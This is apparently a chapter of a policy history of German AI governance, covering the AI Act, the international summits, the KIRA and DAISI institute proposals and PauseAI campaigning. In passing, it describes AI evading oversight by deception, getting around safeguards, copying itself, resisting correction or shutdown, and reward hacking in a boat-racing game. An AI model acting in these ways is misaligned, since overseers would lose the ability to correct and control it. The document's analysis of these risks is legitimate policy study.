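"Mandatory self-regulation" meant that a company would have to follow a code but would not initially be fined for breaking it. The three governments argued that the technology was changing too fast for untested legal rules. They also opposed binding only the largest providers, most of them American, at the start, because they feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. Wissing told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to be among the leaders in AI.

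For most harms, the three governments were right that the risk lies in how a model is used. A model that sorts job applications unfairly harms nobody until an employer uses it. But loss of control may occur before a model has any customers. The OpenAI model behind the break-in of summer 2026 was still being tested, and a law that regulates only applications does not cover such a case. In 2023 this problem was still hypothetical, and the governments could fairly say that they did not want to write laws for it. But two weeks earlier, Germany had signed a declaration at Bletchley that attributed risks to the capabilities of the models themselves.

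Of German firms, Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that developed language models, had the most to gain from the paper. On 6 November 2023, four days after the summit, it announced that investors including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz had committed more than 500 million dollars to it, and Habeck publicly welcomed the news. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The news site Euractiv reported that month that Aleph Alpha was pressing the German government and had very high-level connections to it. The start-up Mistral was pressing the French government with the help of a former digital minister, Cédric O.

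The timing and the contacts are consistent with one company having influenced German policy, and lobbying probably made the government firmer. But ministers hardly needed persuading. The government had thought about AI in terms of applications since 2018, and the study commission had recommended limiting requirements to high-risk uses. The opposition wanted even more freedom for developers. Brandl told Christmann in the committee that it was better to ask how to get more European models than how to regulate the few that existed.

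The three governments did not get their way. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and additional ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them and reduce the risks. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, repeat the phrase from Bletchley about unintended issues of control. Wissing's ministry withheld its approval until the end of January 2024, and then Germany voted for the Act.

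Aleph Alpha had never trained anything near that threshold, so the strictest rules would not have applied to it. In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to make a business, and the company turned to software that helps customers use AI. The government had put the EU's rules on the most dangerous models at risk partly for the sake of a German competitor that largely gave up competing in that field less than a year later. Ministers could not have known this in advance, but it shows how uncertain the benefit was, although they had treated only the danger as speculative.

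### Seoul and Paris

In the committee, Barbara Benkstein (AfD) had asked whether the government planned an institute like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced. Her parliamentary group repeated the question in writing in December, and asked which existing German institution could take on that role if the answer was no. It was the eighteenth of twenty questions, well after one about the carbon dioxide emissions from the German delegation's journey. The question became harder to avoid at the next summit.

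On 21 May 2024, at the summit in Seoul, Germany joined nine other states and the EU in the Seoul Statement of Intent. The signatories undertook to support AI safety institutes and similar public bodies and to work towards an international network between them, but did not strictly promise that each country would found one. The next day Germany also joined a more detailed statement by 27 states and the EU. In it, ministers described how a model could pose a severe risk by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. This fairly closely matches the step in the argument for existential risk in which humans lose control of AI.

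When the network of institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members included France, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Germany took part only through the EU. The German government did not decide to found an institute until June 2026, two years after Seoul, and small think tanks criticised the delay.

Much of this inaction has innocent explanations. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, the country held an election the following February, and the new digital ministry started work only in May 2025. Officials could also point out that the Commission's AI Office supervises the largest models. But Japan and Singapore had their institutes within months of Bletchley, and the German coalition had a full year between that summit and its collapse. An institute also costs little compared with the 3 billion euros of the AI strategy. Most likely, no minister thought an institute was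 urgent. This is an inference from their inaction, which could reflect anything from firm disbelief in the risk to not having read the Seoul text.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was easier for Germany. The French hosts had replaced "safety" in the title with "action", and investment dominated the two days. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI in Europe. US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, including Germany, China and India, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused, and Britain complained that the statement did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

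The Germans had needed to lobby for a single session on opportunities at Bletchley, but fifteen months later opportunities were the summit's main subject. The international report on the safety of advanced AI, to which Krüger of DFKI had contributed as Germany's nominee, came out shortly before the summit and got much less attention than the investment plans. The German government did not dispute the report's findings but, judging by its public statements, did nothing in particular with them.

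### Delhi, February 2026

Karsten Wildberger (CDU) had headed the new digital ministry for nine months when journalists asked him about superintelligence on his flight to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had made the subject hard to avoid. According to *Wenn das jemand baut, sterben alle*, a news agency report in the Hamburg newspaper MOPO, Wildberger said that he did not blindly glorify technology and did see "dangers and challenges". He said some risks were already visible without any super-AI. For example, people who handed over a large part of their usual activities to AI were taking a first step into dependence. He also thought it right that the debate about safety was getting more attention.

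Wildberger moved the conversation from superintelligence to something more familiar, as Christmann had done in 2023, but he did not say that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. The danger he chose is also closer to theirs than it sounds. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover, by handing one task after another to AI until they could no longer take them back. They count this as an existential risk. Wildberger mentioned only the first step of this process and probably did not mean to go so far.

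Krüger was more relaxed. MOPO quotes his advice from a recent radio interview to "wait and see." He said skilled software developers still had to supervise AI systems on more complex programming tasks, and systems that improve themselves without human feedback were still far off. He did not see the great breakthrough to full autonomy "at the moment". The study commission had given parliament similar reassurance in 2020. Both assessments describe the present accurately but leave open how much warning we will get when that changes.

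Germany's business in Delhi was mainly economic. On 18 February Wildberger and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched an AI pact. In BMDS's *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI* (2026), Wildberger said the pact would create opportunities for growth, diversify supply chains and strengthen Germany's digital sovereignty. Managers from the car industry, software companies and start-ups accompanied him. One of the pact's six fields is trustworthy and ethical AI. Under it, the two countries want to exchange experience on transparency and risk management "while avoiding unnecessary and restrictive regulatory frameworks", with no mention of loss of control.

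A second German delegation took AI safety a little further. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, hosted a group under Kristina Sinemus, the digital minister of the state of Hesse, according to the foundation's *High-ranking German delegation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The foundation presented a report with an Indian research centre on how developers can build safety and responsibility into AI systems from design to deployment. The report dealt with product safety, much as Heesen had described it in 2023.

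In a building next door, several hundred researchers, investors and campaigners were discussing AI safety, which the official programme mostly left out. Peer (2026), in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw*, reports that almost everyone raised a hand when a moderator asked who thought there was at least a 10 per cent probability that humanity would lose control of AI. The vote is little evidence of the actual probability, since people who travel to Delhi for a meeting on AI safety are not a random sample. But their reasons were more specific than in 2023. Bengio told them that agents were the systems that create the catastrophic dangers, and that companies were under enormous commercial pressure to sell them. By then, developers were using a program called Open Claw to build their own agents, which had access to sensitive data and very little supervision.

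Wildberger summed up his view on the plane: "We have to master the technology in order to control it." China and the United States were developing AI anyway, he said, so Germany had to be part of it. This is the best version of the official position, because it makes competitiveness a condition of safety instead of a rival to it. A country without experts who understand frontier models cannot check what their makers say about them. But Germany could master AI either by building more of it, which would create an industry and add a competitor to the race, or by learning to test other developers' models, which would enable it to notice when something is wrong. The pact with India supported building AI, and Germany still had no institute for testing it.

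## Berlin think tanks that argued for state expertise on advanced AI

A few people in Berlin, most of them at the KIRA Center, had been asking the federal government to build its own expertise on frontier AI since at least October 2024. At least some people at KIRA thought AI could lead to human extinction, but KIRA argued its case to the government mainly in terms of security and competition.

### KIRA's people and money

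Daniel Privitera, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, founded KIRA in 2023 with Charlotte Siegmann, who had defended the extinction statement that May. *AI Act* (2023), an interview in the specialist political publication Table.Media, introduced Privitera as head of the "Center for AI Risks and Impacts", the name KIRA abbreviates in German. The long form is still the organisation's legal name, but its staff now usually call it the KIRA Center and describe it as "an independent think tank".

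KIRA told the Bundestag in January 2024 that it studies how advanced AI affects society, helps policymakers and the public understand the technology, and wants a future in which AI is "useful, safe and fair" (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024). This description, which KIRA has not changed since, doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Implisense's company profile, *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*, gives KIRA's charitable purpose as supporting democracy, in particular by informing people about the dangers that advanced AI may pose to democracy. We can't infer much about the founders' main worry from this, because they had to choose from the purposes that German tax law counts as charitable.

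The figures below come from KIRA's declarations to the Lobbyregister in April 2024, December 2025 and June 2026. The register records amounts as ranges, which are rounded here to the nearest thousand euros.

| Year | Donations | Largest declared donors | Spending on lobbying | Full-time posts in lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | 70,000–80,000 | GTR Foundation (30,000–40,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (10,000–20,000) | 20,000–30,000 | 2.0 |
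| 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | Reinhard Wiesemann (50,000–60,000), Joel Richard (40,000–50,000), GTR Foundation (30,000–40,000) | 40,000–50,000 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 170,000–180,000 | GTR Foundation (110,000–120,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (30,000–40,000), Mercator Stiftung (10,000–20,000) | 110,000–120,000 | 2.25 |

KIRA only has to name donors who gave more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the total, so smaller donors do not appear. It received no public grant above 10,000 euros in any of these years. The staff posts cover only lobbying, so the whole staff may be somewhat larger.

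Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht do the lobbying. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University, and Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. Leicht is also a visiting scholar at an American think tank, where he studies the geopolitics of AI and the role "middle powers" can play in it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht*.

### From the AI Act to an institute

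Privitera's interview appeared on 24 November 2023, six days after news broke of the joint paper by Germany, France and Italy. Negotiations on the AI Act had stalled over the rules for foundation models. The headline gave Privitera's position: "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". KIRA told the Lobbyregister that it wanted binding transparency and evaluation duties for providers of general-purpose AI, instead of leaving everything to the users. After the negotiators agreed on such duties in December, KIRA urged the federal government to approve them.

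Someone who fears superintelligence has a good reason to take this position, because the danger in the four-step argument comes from the most capable systems. But someone who cared only about German start-ups could also want strict rules that apply to a few American laboratories and leave everybody else alone. The position's weakness is that danger and general ability do not always go together. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which are specialised but might help someone design a pathogen.

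KIRA's next proposal, *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024), concerned the government's own knowledge. Privitera and Leicht described AI as a former niche topic that had become central to economic and security policy. Other countries were quickly founding AI security authorities, hiring technical experts and setting up committees with business and science. They wrote that Germany showed far too little of this determination, although it would soon have to implement the AI Act.

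In March 2025 KIRA called specifically for a German AI security institute. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, an article for the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background, Fox and Leicht (2025) write that the United States and China both expect AI to become central to the economy and society within a few years, and that both regard it as a military danger in the hands of a rival. If the two countries are right, Germany is in an awkward position, since it is at most a minor adversary in China's plans and not necessarily an essential partner in America's. The Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, had published a proposal for an AI coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, without Germany.

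Fox and Leicht conclude that Germany needs its own experts. Its partners might not share what their institutes find, especially if the findings affect their national interests. Even if they do, someone in Berlin has to be able to understand the information and act on it. The Commission's AI Office cannot replace national experts, because it has no mandate for national security. It is also a regulator, and Fox and Leicht expect companies to work more openly with a body that has no power over them.

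They wanted the institute to have at most three tasks: spotting new developments in AI early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats. It would not study the social consequences of AI in general or write rules. They suggested a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, like the innovation agency SPRIND, so that it could recruit quickly and pay competitive salaries. They cited Britain's planned spending of roughly 60 million euros a year as a guide to the budget.

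The article mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. Read literally, "AI-enabled threats" excludes loss of control, since it suggests a hostile state or a criminal using AI as a tool. But Fox and Leicht took as their model the British institute, whose researchers also study whether people could lose control of AI. They could therefore expect a German copy to do the same without arguing for it in advance.

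Fox and Leicht correctly write in the body of the article that Germany and Italy were the only signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent outside the international network of institutes. The article's best-known line, in the introduction, is that only Germany and Italy were missing from the network, which is too sweeping because most countries were missing. Countries could join without having their own institute. Australia was a member from the start but announced its institute only in November 2025, so Germany could perhaps have joined much earlier by sending people from an existing authority.

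A more serious objection is that the institute would lack powers. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, an institute could do impressive research "that leads to zero changes". Fox and Leicht's reason for keeping the institute away from regulation is still sound, because laboratories do not have to show a German institute anything. But an adviser who finds something alarming needs to know which authority to call, and their article does not cover this.

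### Sovereignty first, extinction in the small print

In September 2025 KIRA turned to a more conventional subject and sent the government and members of parliament a 31-page paper on how Germany could expand its computing capacity for AI. The paper called for more data centres, which people who want to slow down AI do not usually do, and proposed faster building permits and better IT security for them.

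*Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario that Fox wrote with a small group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors, gives the fullest explanation of how the two aims fit together. It follows two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031 as Europe loses its say over its own future. Fox and his co-authors admit that the story is almost exclusively about sovereignty. They say they chose this focus because Europe needs leverage before it can do anything else, including reducing the risks. On the same page they write that there is a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, and that the worst cases could include human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

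They wrote in a personal capacity, so this is not KIRA's official view. But they thank Leicht for input that "heavily shaped the final storyline" and Privitera for feedback, which makes it the best available guide to how people at KIRA think. It suggests that they left extinction out of their articles for officials because they thought other arguments would work better in Berlin, though they may simply have believed that cyberattacks were the more urgent problem.

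Their reasoning is convincing for expertise, since a government that understands frontier models can judge a proposed treaty and check whether others keep to it. It is less convincing for industrial strength. A Europe that caught up with the United States and China would have more influence over the rules of the race, but it would also be a third competitor. Fox and his co-authors expect a strong Europe to act more responsibly than the present leaders, citing its record on fundamental rights. That record does not show how European companies would behave if they led.

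Privitera has since become more direct in public. In a television interview scheduled for 10 October 2026, he says he is worried and that we are heading for a situation that is hard to imagine. According to the broadcaster Phoenix, he is most concerned that AI increasingly helps to develop itself. He calls for international rules and mechanisms that could slow development if necessary, and he also expects AI to save lives through new medicines. Laboratory employees make a similar demand in *Pacing the Frontier*.

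### How a small office got a hearing

KIRA's people gained most of their reputation outside Germany. Privitera was a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report. He was then special adviser to Yoshua Bengio, chair of the second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), during its planning phase from February to July 2025. Afterwards he was a consultant to the report's team. Fox co-wrote both reports, according to Europe 2031's *About*.

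Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, a leading machine learning researcher, was also a senior adviser to the second report. The institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026* announces that its group leaders contributed and describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries. Krüger, who sat on that panel for the German government, also contributed to the first of the shorter updates published between the annual reports, according to DFKI.

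The reports summarise the evidence and do not recommend policies. Contributors gain knowledge and contacts without committing to a conclusion. Krüger and Privitera both contributed, but in 2026 Krüger advised people to "wait and see" while Privitera called for a way to slow AI down.

Privitera's work on the EU code of practice had more direct consequences. The code, published in July 2025, tells developers of general-purpose models how they can fulfil their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, including the Frankfurt law professor Alexander Peukert, who helped lead the work on copyright. The AI & Data Summit's page on Privitera lists him as a vice-chair for the chapter on safety and security. This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which matches the position he took in November 2023. It requires developers of these models to assess four risks in every case: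 loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the spring of 2025, Privitera was helping to write rules on loss of control for a European code, while his colleagues in Berlin argued for an institute without using the term. We should not credit him with the result, since he was one of several chairs and vice-chairs, hundreds of participants commented on the drafts, and the recitals of the Act already mentioned loss of control. But the code probably did more about it than anything KIRA published in German. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer who does not sign must still show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act.

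In Germany, KIRA used newsletters that officials read at work and events where they meet industry. Bitkom runs an annual AI & Data Summit in Berlin. Privitera gave a keynote there on 16 September 2025, *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (2025). A year later, Fox led a workshop, *After Europe 2031* (2026), about an action plan for the EU that he had co-written. The organisers' announcement of the workshop used the words "competitiveness", "security" and "sovereignty". Privitera also belongs to the circle of technology advisers to the Munich Security Conference, where ministers and generals meet every February.

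### Interface and the Saarbrücken concept

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank older and larger than KIRA, worked on general-purpose AI before KIRA did. It renamed itself interface in 2024 and covers technology policy from cybersecurity to semiconductors. Sabrina Küspert was a fellow there while she was also at Oxford. According to Mercator Kolleg, a German fellowship programme for international affairs, she had earlier helped the Boston Consulting Group set up its responsible AI practice, and then studied how international cooperation and laws such as the AI Act could make the development of general-purpose AI trustworthy.

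In July 2023 Küspert and Pegah Maham published a map of the risks of general-purpose AI for the think tank. They sorted the risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic effects, so discrimination and the concentration of economic power appear in the same scheme as biological weapons. The map is a practical answer to people who say one must choose between present and future harms. It also shows why developers should have duties of their own, since a fault in an underlying model can spread to many products and the companies using the model often cannot fix it. Küspert later joined the European Commission's AI Office.

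In October 2025, a group of German researchers proposed a rival design for a German institute, which Pralle and colleagues call broader than the others. It is very probably the concept for a "German AI Safety Institute" (DAISI) in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* by CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI in which DFKI takes part. Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI developed the concept with Kristian Kersting, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, a psychologist from Freiburg, and two researchers from CISPA, the cybersecurity centre in Saarbrücken.

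Kersting's support for an institute does not necessarily mean he has given up his doubts about AGI. He had already asked for a public home for large models in 2023, and the DAISI concept's motto is "not to slow down, but to enable". Baum wants the institute to be "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, frontier laboratories, industry, universities and the authorities, because another separate centre would further fragment German research.

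KIRA and the DAISI group therefore wanted the same kind of body but disagreed about its design. Fox and Leicht wanted a small, independent office with a narrow mandate that could react within days. The DAISI design, an umbrella organisation for many institutions, could draw on far more people, including those who already have laboratories and doctoral students, but its partners would probably take longer to agree. It also suits the DAISI group's own institutions, which would take part in it. KIRA had no laboratory to offer and no such interest, though a state that wants advice on frontier AI will also need think tanks.

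### Which proposals became policy

Both of KIRA's main proposals became policy, at least in part. The AI Act, which Germany voted for, imposes its strictest rules for general-purpose AI on the most powerful models. In June 2026 the National Security Council decided to found DE-AISI, which will advise the government but have no regulatory role, much as Fox and Leicht had recommended fifteen months earlier. The government has so far not adopted their proposal to make the institute a GmbH. The institute also began with staff from BSI and BNetzA, although Fox and Leicht had wanted it clearly separated from BNetzA.

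KIRA deserves little of the credit for the AI Act. The European Parliament had called for duties on developers when KIRA was a few months old, and the negotiators in Brussels adopted them against the German government's wishes. KIRA urged the government to approve the compromise, but so did many others, and by then a German refusal would have endangered the whole law.

Its influence on the institute is harder to judge. The article of March 2025 went to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the digital and economics ministries just as the old government was leaving, and nothing visible happened for a year. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to a small circle. CERTAIN points out that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that took part, and says this gave the question new urgency. The German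 ministries of digital affairs and the interior were already talking to BSI about it. The government may therefore have been reacting to a cybersecurity problem, and may have done the same without KIRA.

By June 2026 business associations were also asking for an institute. Bitkom wanted a quick cabinet decision and close coordination with the British and American institutes. The KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies, demanded an institute to prepare the country for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the Lobbyregister entry *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). The entry dates from 29 June, three weeks after the government's decision, so it is better evidence of the idea's popularity than of what led to the decision.

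Still, Mythos proved KIRA right on an important point. Fox and Leicht had warned that Germany could not count on being included when others tested dangerous models. A ministry that suddenly needs a plan will often take one that already exists, and by 2026 officials had at least two to choose from. The decision resembles KIRA's design, which is some evidence that officials read it, but not strong evidence, because everybody in the debate was copying the British institute. Most proposals for the annual budget, for example, are between 60 and 75 million euros, close to what Britain spends.

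It seems most likely that KIRA helped determine what kind of institute Germany would found and that Mythos determined the timing. KIRA did much less to persuade officials that AI could end humanity, and it did not try to do so in the article it sent them.

### Donors and effective altruism

Critics of AI safety organisations often ask who funds them. AlgorithmWatch notes that Open Philanthropy, an American funder with close ties to effective altruism, has directed 336 million dollars to alignment research. It sees this as a sign of how far the scenario of a hostile superintelligence determines funding. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, so one donor's worries can strongly influence which subjects researchers and think tanks take up.

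The criticism applies to interface more clearly than to KIRA. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung* (2022) records a grant of 390,528 euros for analysis of AI policy, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". That is about as much as KIRA received in donations from all sources in its first three years. The grant probably helped make general-purpose AI a subject in Berlin before ChatGPT existed. But the think tank did not talk only about extinction, and its map of risks includes discrimination and economic inequality.

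KIRA's declared large donors do not include Open Philanthropy or any AI company. This does not settle how close KIRA is to effective altruism, because the Lobbyregister does not list the GTR Foundation's aims or sources of money, and people can share a movement's ideas without taking its money. KIRA's dependence on GTR is a problem in any case. The foundation supplied between 61 and 71 per cent of donations in 2025, and an organisation that relies so heavily on one donor would find it hard to publish something the donor disliked. KIRA could answer part of the criticism by explaining who is behind the foundation.

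The usual reply is that the public can check the arguments regardless of who paid for them. This reply works well for the institute because even a reader who rejects longtermism entirely can agree that Germany should be able to test a model that breaks into computers. Fox and his co-authors give a similar answer to people who distrust the companies. They concede that some heads of technology firms have made false claims and profit from the boom, but note that these people's forecasts about AI have proved more accurate than those of European sceptics. They want Europeans to examine such claims instead of dismissing them.

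The critics' argument about openness is stronger. If KIRA's staff think AI might kill everyone, officials who receive a paper on national security from them may want to know that. Siegmann stated this view openly in 2023 and Fox put his name to it in 2026, but an official who read only the March 2025 article could not have guessed it. Leaving it out may have made the proposal easier to accept. It also meant the government could found an institute without deciding whether loss of control was a real danger.

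## Campaign groups that took the warning to the public

KIRA left extinction out of the article it sent to the ministries, but an earlier text for much the same readers had focused on it. Karl von Wendt, the novelist whom Heil interviewed in 2024, published an introduction to uncontrollable AI as an existential risk in the autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it for politicians, other decision-makers and scientists outside the field, and hoped to encourage research in Germany and the EU.

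### Von Wendt's four hypotheses

Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its actions. His case consists of four hypotheses:

1. Certain kinds of AI are uncontrollable.
2. An uncontrollable AI that pursues the wrong goal is an existential risk.
3. Nobody knows how to give such an AI a goal that rules this risk out with sufficient probability.
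4. Uncontrollable AI may be technically possible before 2040.

He explains the first hypothesis as a game. The AI works towards one state of the world, while people want another and try to correct the AI or switch it off. Whichever side gets its way wins. Chess and Go programs beat people but can't do most of what people can do. An AI would likewise need only the skills to win this game, such as planning and manipulating people. Von Wendt later told Heil that such a system might still be unable to fry an egg. The same answer applies to Kersting's remark about pizza and the cello.

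For the second and third hypotheses, von Wendt points to what people forget to specify when they give an AI a goal. If the goal does not mention the Earth's temperature, the AI might build so many computers that the planet becomes too hot for people. We could forbid that in advance, but other dangers may be unknown to us, as the harm from carbon dioxide was to early industrialists. He also cites an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*. It steered in circles to collect bonus points and never finished the course. The designers could correct that mistake, but they could not correct one in an AI that resists changes to its goal.

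The date in the fourth hypothesis is the weakest part. Von Wendt cited expert surveys that gave a roughly 25 per cent probability that AGI would be possible before 2040. He treated this as a lower limit on the chance of uncontrollable AI, because an AI might become uncontrollable without being general. But that assumes every AGI would be uncontrollable, and a system only as capable as a person might not be, since states routinely control people. His practical conclusion, that research should start early, would hold even if the chance were 5 per cent. By early 2024 he feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade.

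### Why he avoided the word "superintelligence"

In a companion piece, von Wendt described his frustration at discussing the subject with people outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities. He thought "superintelligence" and "AGI" were vague and sounded like science fiction. Both terms also use the human mind as the standard, which can lead people to confuse consciousness with capability, as the Ethics Council's term "strong AI" does. Leading laboratories openly want to build AGI and would fight a ban on it, but von Wendt guessed that few developers would defend "uncontrollable AI". Anyone who wanted to build it would have to prove that it was beneficial.

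The word "uncontrollable" makes it easier for people to agree, even if they concede nothing. A minister can condemn uncontrollable AI while believing that no company is building it. The dispute then becomes about which systems count as uncontrollable, and von Wendt admitted that the necessary conditions were unclear.

The main text drew no comments on one of the forums where von Wendt posted it. The companion piece drew six, half of them his own replies. One reader agreed with him and added that engineers who find AGI far-fetched would firmly oppose a factory or a program that nobody can control. The same reader thought that talk of superintelligence had tempted entrepreneurs to build it, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both publicly praised Bostrom's book before they founded OpenAI. Another commenter proposed the term "rogue AI" because it is shorter. This commenter had found that most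 people are afraid of AI, but that even technical people think it silly to expect human-level AI to turn quickly into something far superior. Von Wendt replied that novelists like himself may have made it harder to think clearly about the future. The commenters already shared his worry, so on that forum he had not reached the officials and scientists he was writing for.

### His complaint about research in the EU

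Von Wendt wrote that academics in the EU apparently ignored the topic completely. That was too strong, because Müller and Cannon had published their objection the year before and Häggström had answered it from Gothenburg. Still, in early September 2022 von Wendt knew of no project on the risks of uncontrollable or superintelligent AI at any public or private research institute in the EU.

He repeated the complaint about Germany in 2024, and Heil partly disagreed. Heil pointed out that the Ethics Council, non-governmental organisations and specialists in technology assessment had all studied the risks of AI, though he accepted that they had paid less attention to uncontrollable AI.

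Von Wendt's first demand was for at least one project that would confirm or refute his hypotheses. Heil's project in Karlsruhe, which began in 2024, came close to this and had almost the same title as von Wendt's text. ITAS's publication list shows that the institute had already used the project's title for a lecture in Heidelberg in November 2023. There is no evidence that von Wendt's text led to the lecture or the project. The project description also gives a reason he had not used, that studying the risks early is crucial for the economic success of AI. The team concluded that the futures he feared were "wishful worries".

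### PauseAI Germany

Von Wendt supports a moratorium but calls himself an "Aufklärer", someone who informs the public, and would not necessarily call himself an activist. Activist campaigning came with PauseAI, which a software entrepreneur founded in the Netherlands in 2023, according to the Bavarian church newspaper Sonntagsblatt. By May 2024 PauseAI had German groups in Berlin, Oldenburg and Augsburg, according to the article *PauseAI* in the technology magazine t3n. That month it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Germany, before the Seoul summit.

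Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026) lists an address in Halle and, as of 19 January 2026, 101 members, all individuals. The group declared no donations for 2025, while KIRA took in more than 170,000 euros in donations that year. PauseAI Germany also declared no membership fees, no spending on lobbying and no paid lobbying posts for 2025. Benjamin Schmidt and Simon Skade, who both studied computer science, lead the group, and seven people lobby for it. One of the seven is Evander Hammer, presumably the person von Wendt thanked for comments on his text in 2022.

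Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to work full time for PauseAI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein*. During the interview he had a team of AI agents work on a database of all the journalists in Berlin. The pause he wants would still allow such use, because it would stop only new models.

The group's central demand is a treaty, but it has put the demand in different ways:

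- The entry that PauseAI Germany made in the lobby register on 28 January 2026 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Germany is to press for it in the EU and the United Nations.
- PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026), an international petition of 4 February, asks for binding safety standards and red lines, for instance against systems that improve themselves without control or systematically deceive people.
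- At a rally in Berlin in September, the group wanted a worldwide pause for systems that nobody has shown to be safely controllable, as Berliner Abendblatt's *Demonstration für KI-Regulierung* reported.
- For its Munich rally in November, it asked for a pause in developing the most capable systems until there is broad consensus that safety and democratic control are assured.

These requests are very different. A ban on superintelligence would let companies keep selling all their current products, while a pause on every system that nobody has shown to be controllable could stop all frontier development at once. An official who received all four texts could reasonably ask which request matters most to the group. In May 2024, the movement opposed systems more powerful than GPT-4, which companies have long since built.

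PauseAI wants the treaty to include the United States and China. *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an opinion piece in the Berliner Zeitung from the autumn of 2026, gives the usual reason: a company that stops alone loses customers, capital and staff to its rivals, and a country loses influence, so a pause must bind everyone and be verifiable. The petition explains how this might work. Training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres with special chips, which are hard to hide. States would register large training runs and agree in advance on joint sanctions.

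### Letters and replies

Before the Delhi summit, PauseAI offered its supporters an online tool for writing to politicians. Supporters answered a few questions, checked a drafted message and sent it from their own address, which took about a minute. The tool was ready for thirteen countries, but PauseAI still listed the German campaign as "coming soon". Some Germans may have written anyway, and the group lists direct contact with members of the Bundestag and the European Parliament among its activities. German supporters could also sign a German version of the petition. The English version had 3,889 signatures at one count. More than 150 professors backed the group's summit appeal.

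In March 2026 PauseAI's German home page, *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, displayed three statements that read like replies from members of parliament. One supports red lines, a ban on autonomous weapons and global safety standards, and suggests that Germany contribute more research on safety and controllability. Another calls for binding international agreements to prevent states from racing for the most capable AI. A third wants red lines for applications that endanger security or human rights, such as autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and "nicht kontrollierbare Systemarchitekturen" (uncontrollable system architectures).

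None of the three statements mentions extinction, superintelligence or a pause. The call to prevent a race comes closest to what PauseAI wants, while the list of dangerous applications largely follows the government's old preference for regulating uses. But the list does include uncontrollable systems, so von Wendt was probably right that politicians find the word "uncontrollable" easier to accept. The statements also show that a politician can sound sympathetic while conceding little.

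### Rallies in Berlin and Munich

The German rallies have been small. The news agency dpa counted about 20 people at the Brandenburg Gate in September 2026, while Berliner Zeitung reported about 30. Schmidt told dpa that elected governments, not a few private companies, should decide about such risks.

PauseAI counted about 90 people at a rally in early November. On 14 November it joined protests under the slogan "Stop the AI Race", which it says took place in 17 cities in six countries. It then called a rally for 28 November on the Viktualienmarkt in Munich. The announced speakers were Markus Weiss, another of its leaders, and Tim Schrabback, a professor of astrophysics at the University of Innsbruck. Sonntagsblatt's notice linked the rally to a recent appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres for states to create a multilateral framework for the risks of AI within a year. PauseAI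 wanted the federal government to press urgently for such an agreement.

About 20 people attended PauseAI's London protest in May 2024, t3n reported. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts a march there in February 2026 at more than 300 people and the one in November at hundreds. Berlin's turnout in September 2026 was therefore roughly the same as London's more than two years earlier. The growth from September to November followed a run of alarming news about AI agents, and it is too early to say whether the new people will keep coming.

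### A treaty or an institute

In 2022 von Wendt called for international treaties and a permanent European institution to monitor advanced AI. In Germany, PauseAI took up the call for a treaty, and KIRA took up the call for an expert institute.

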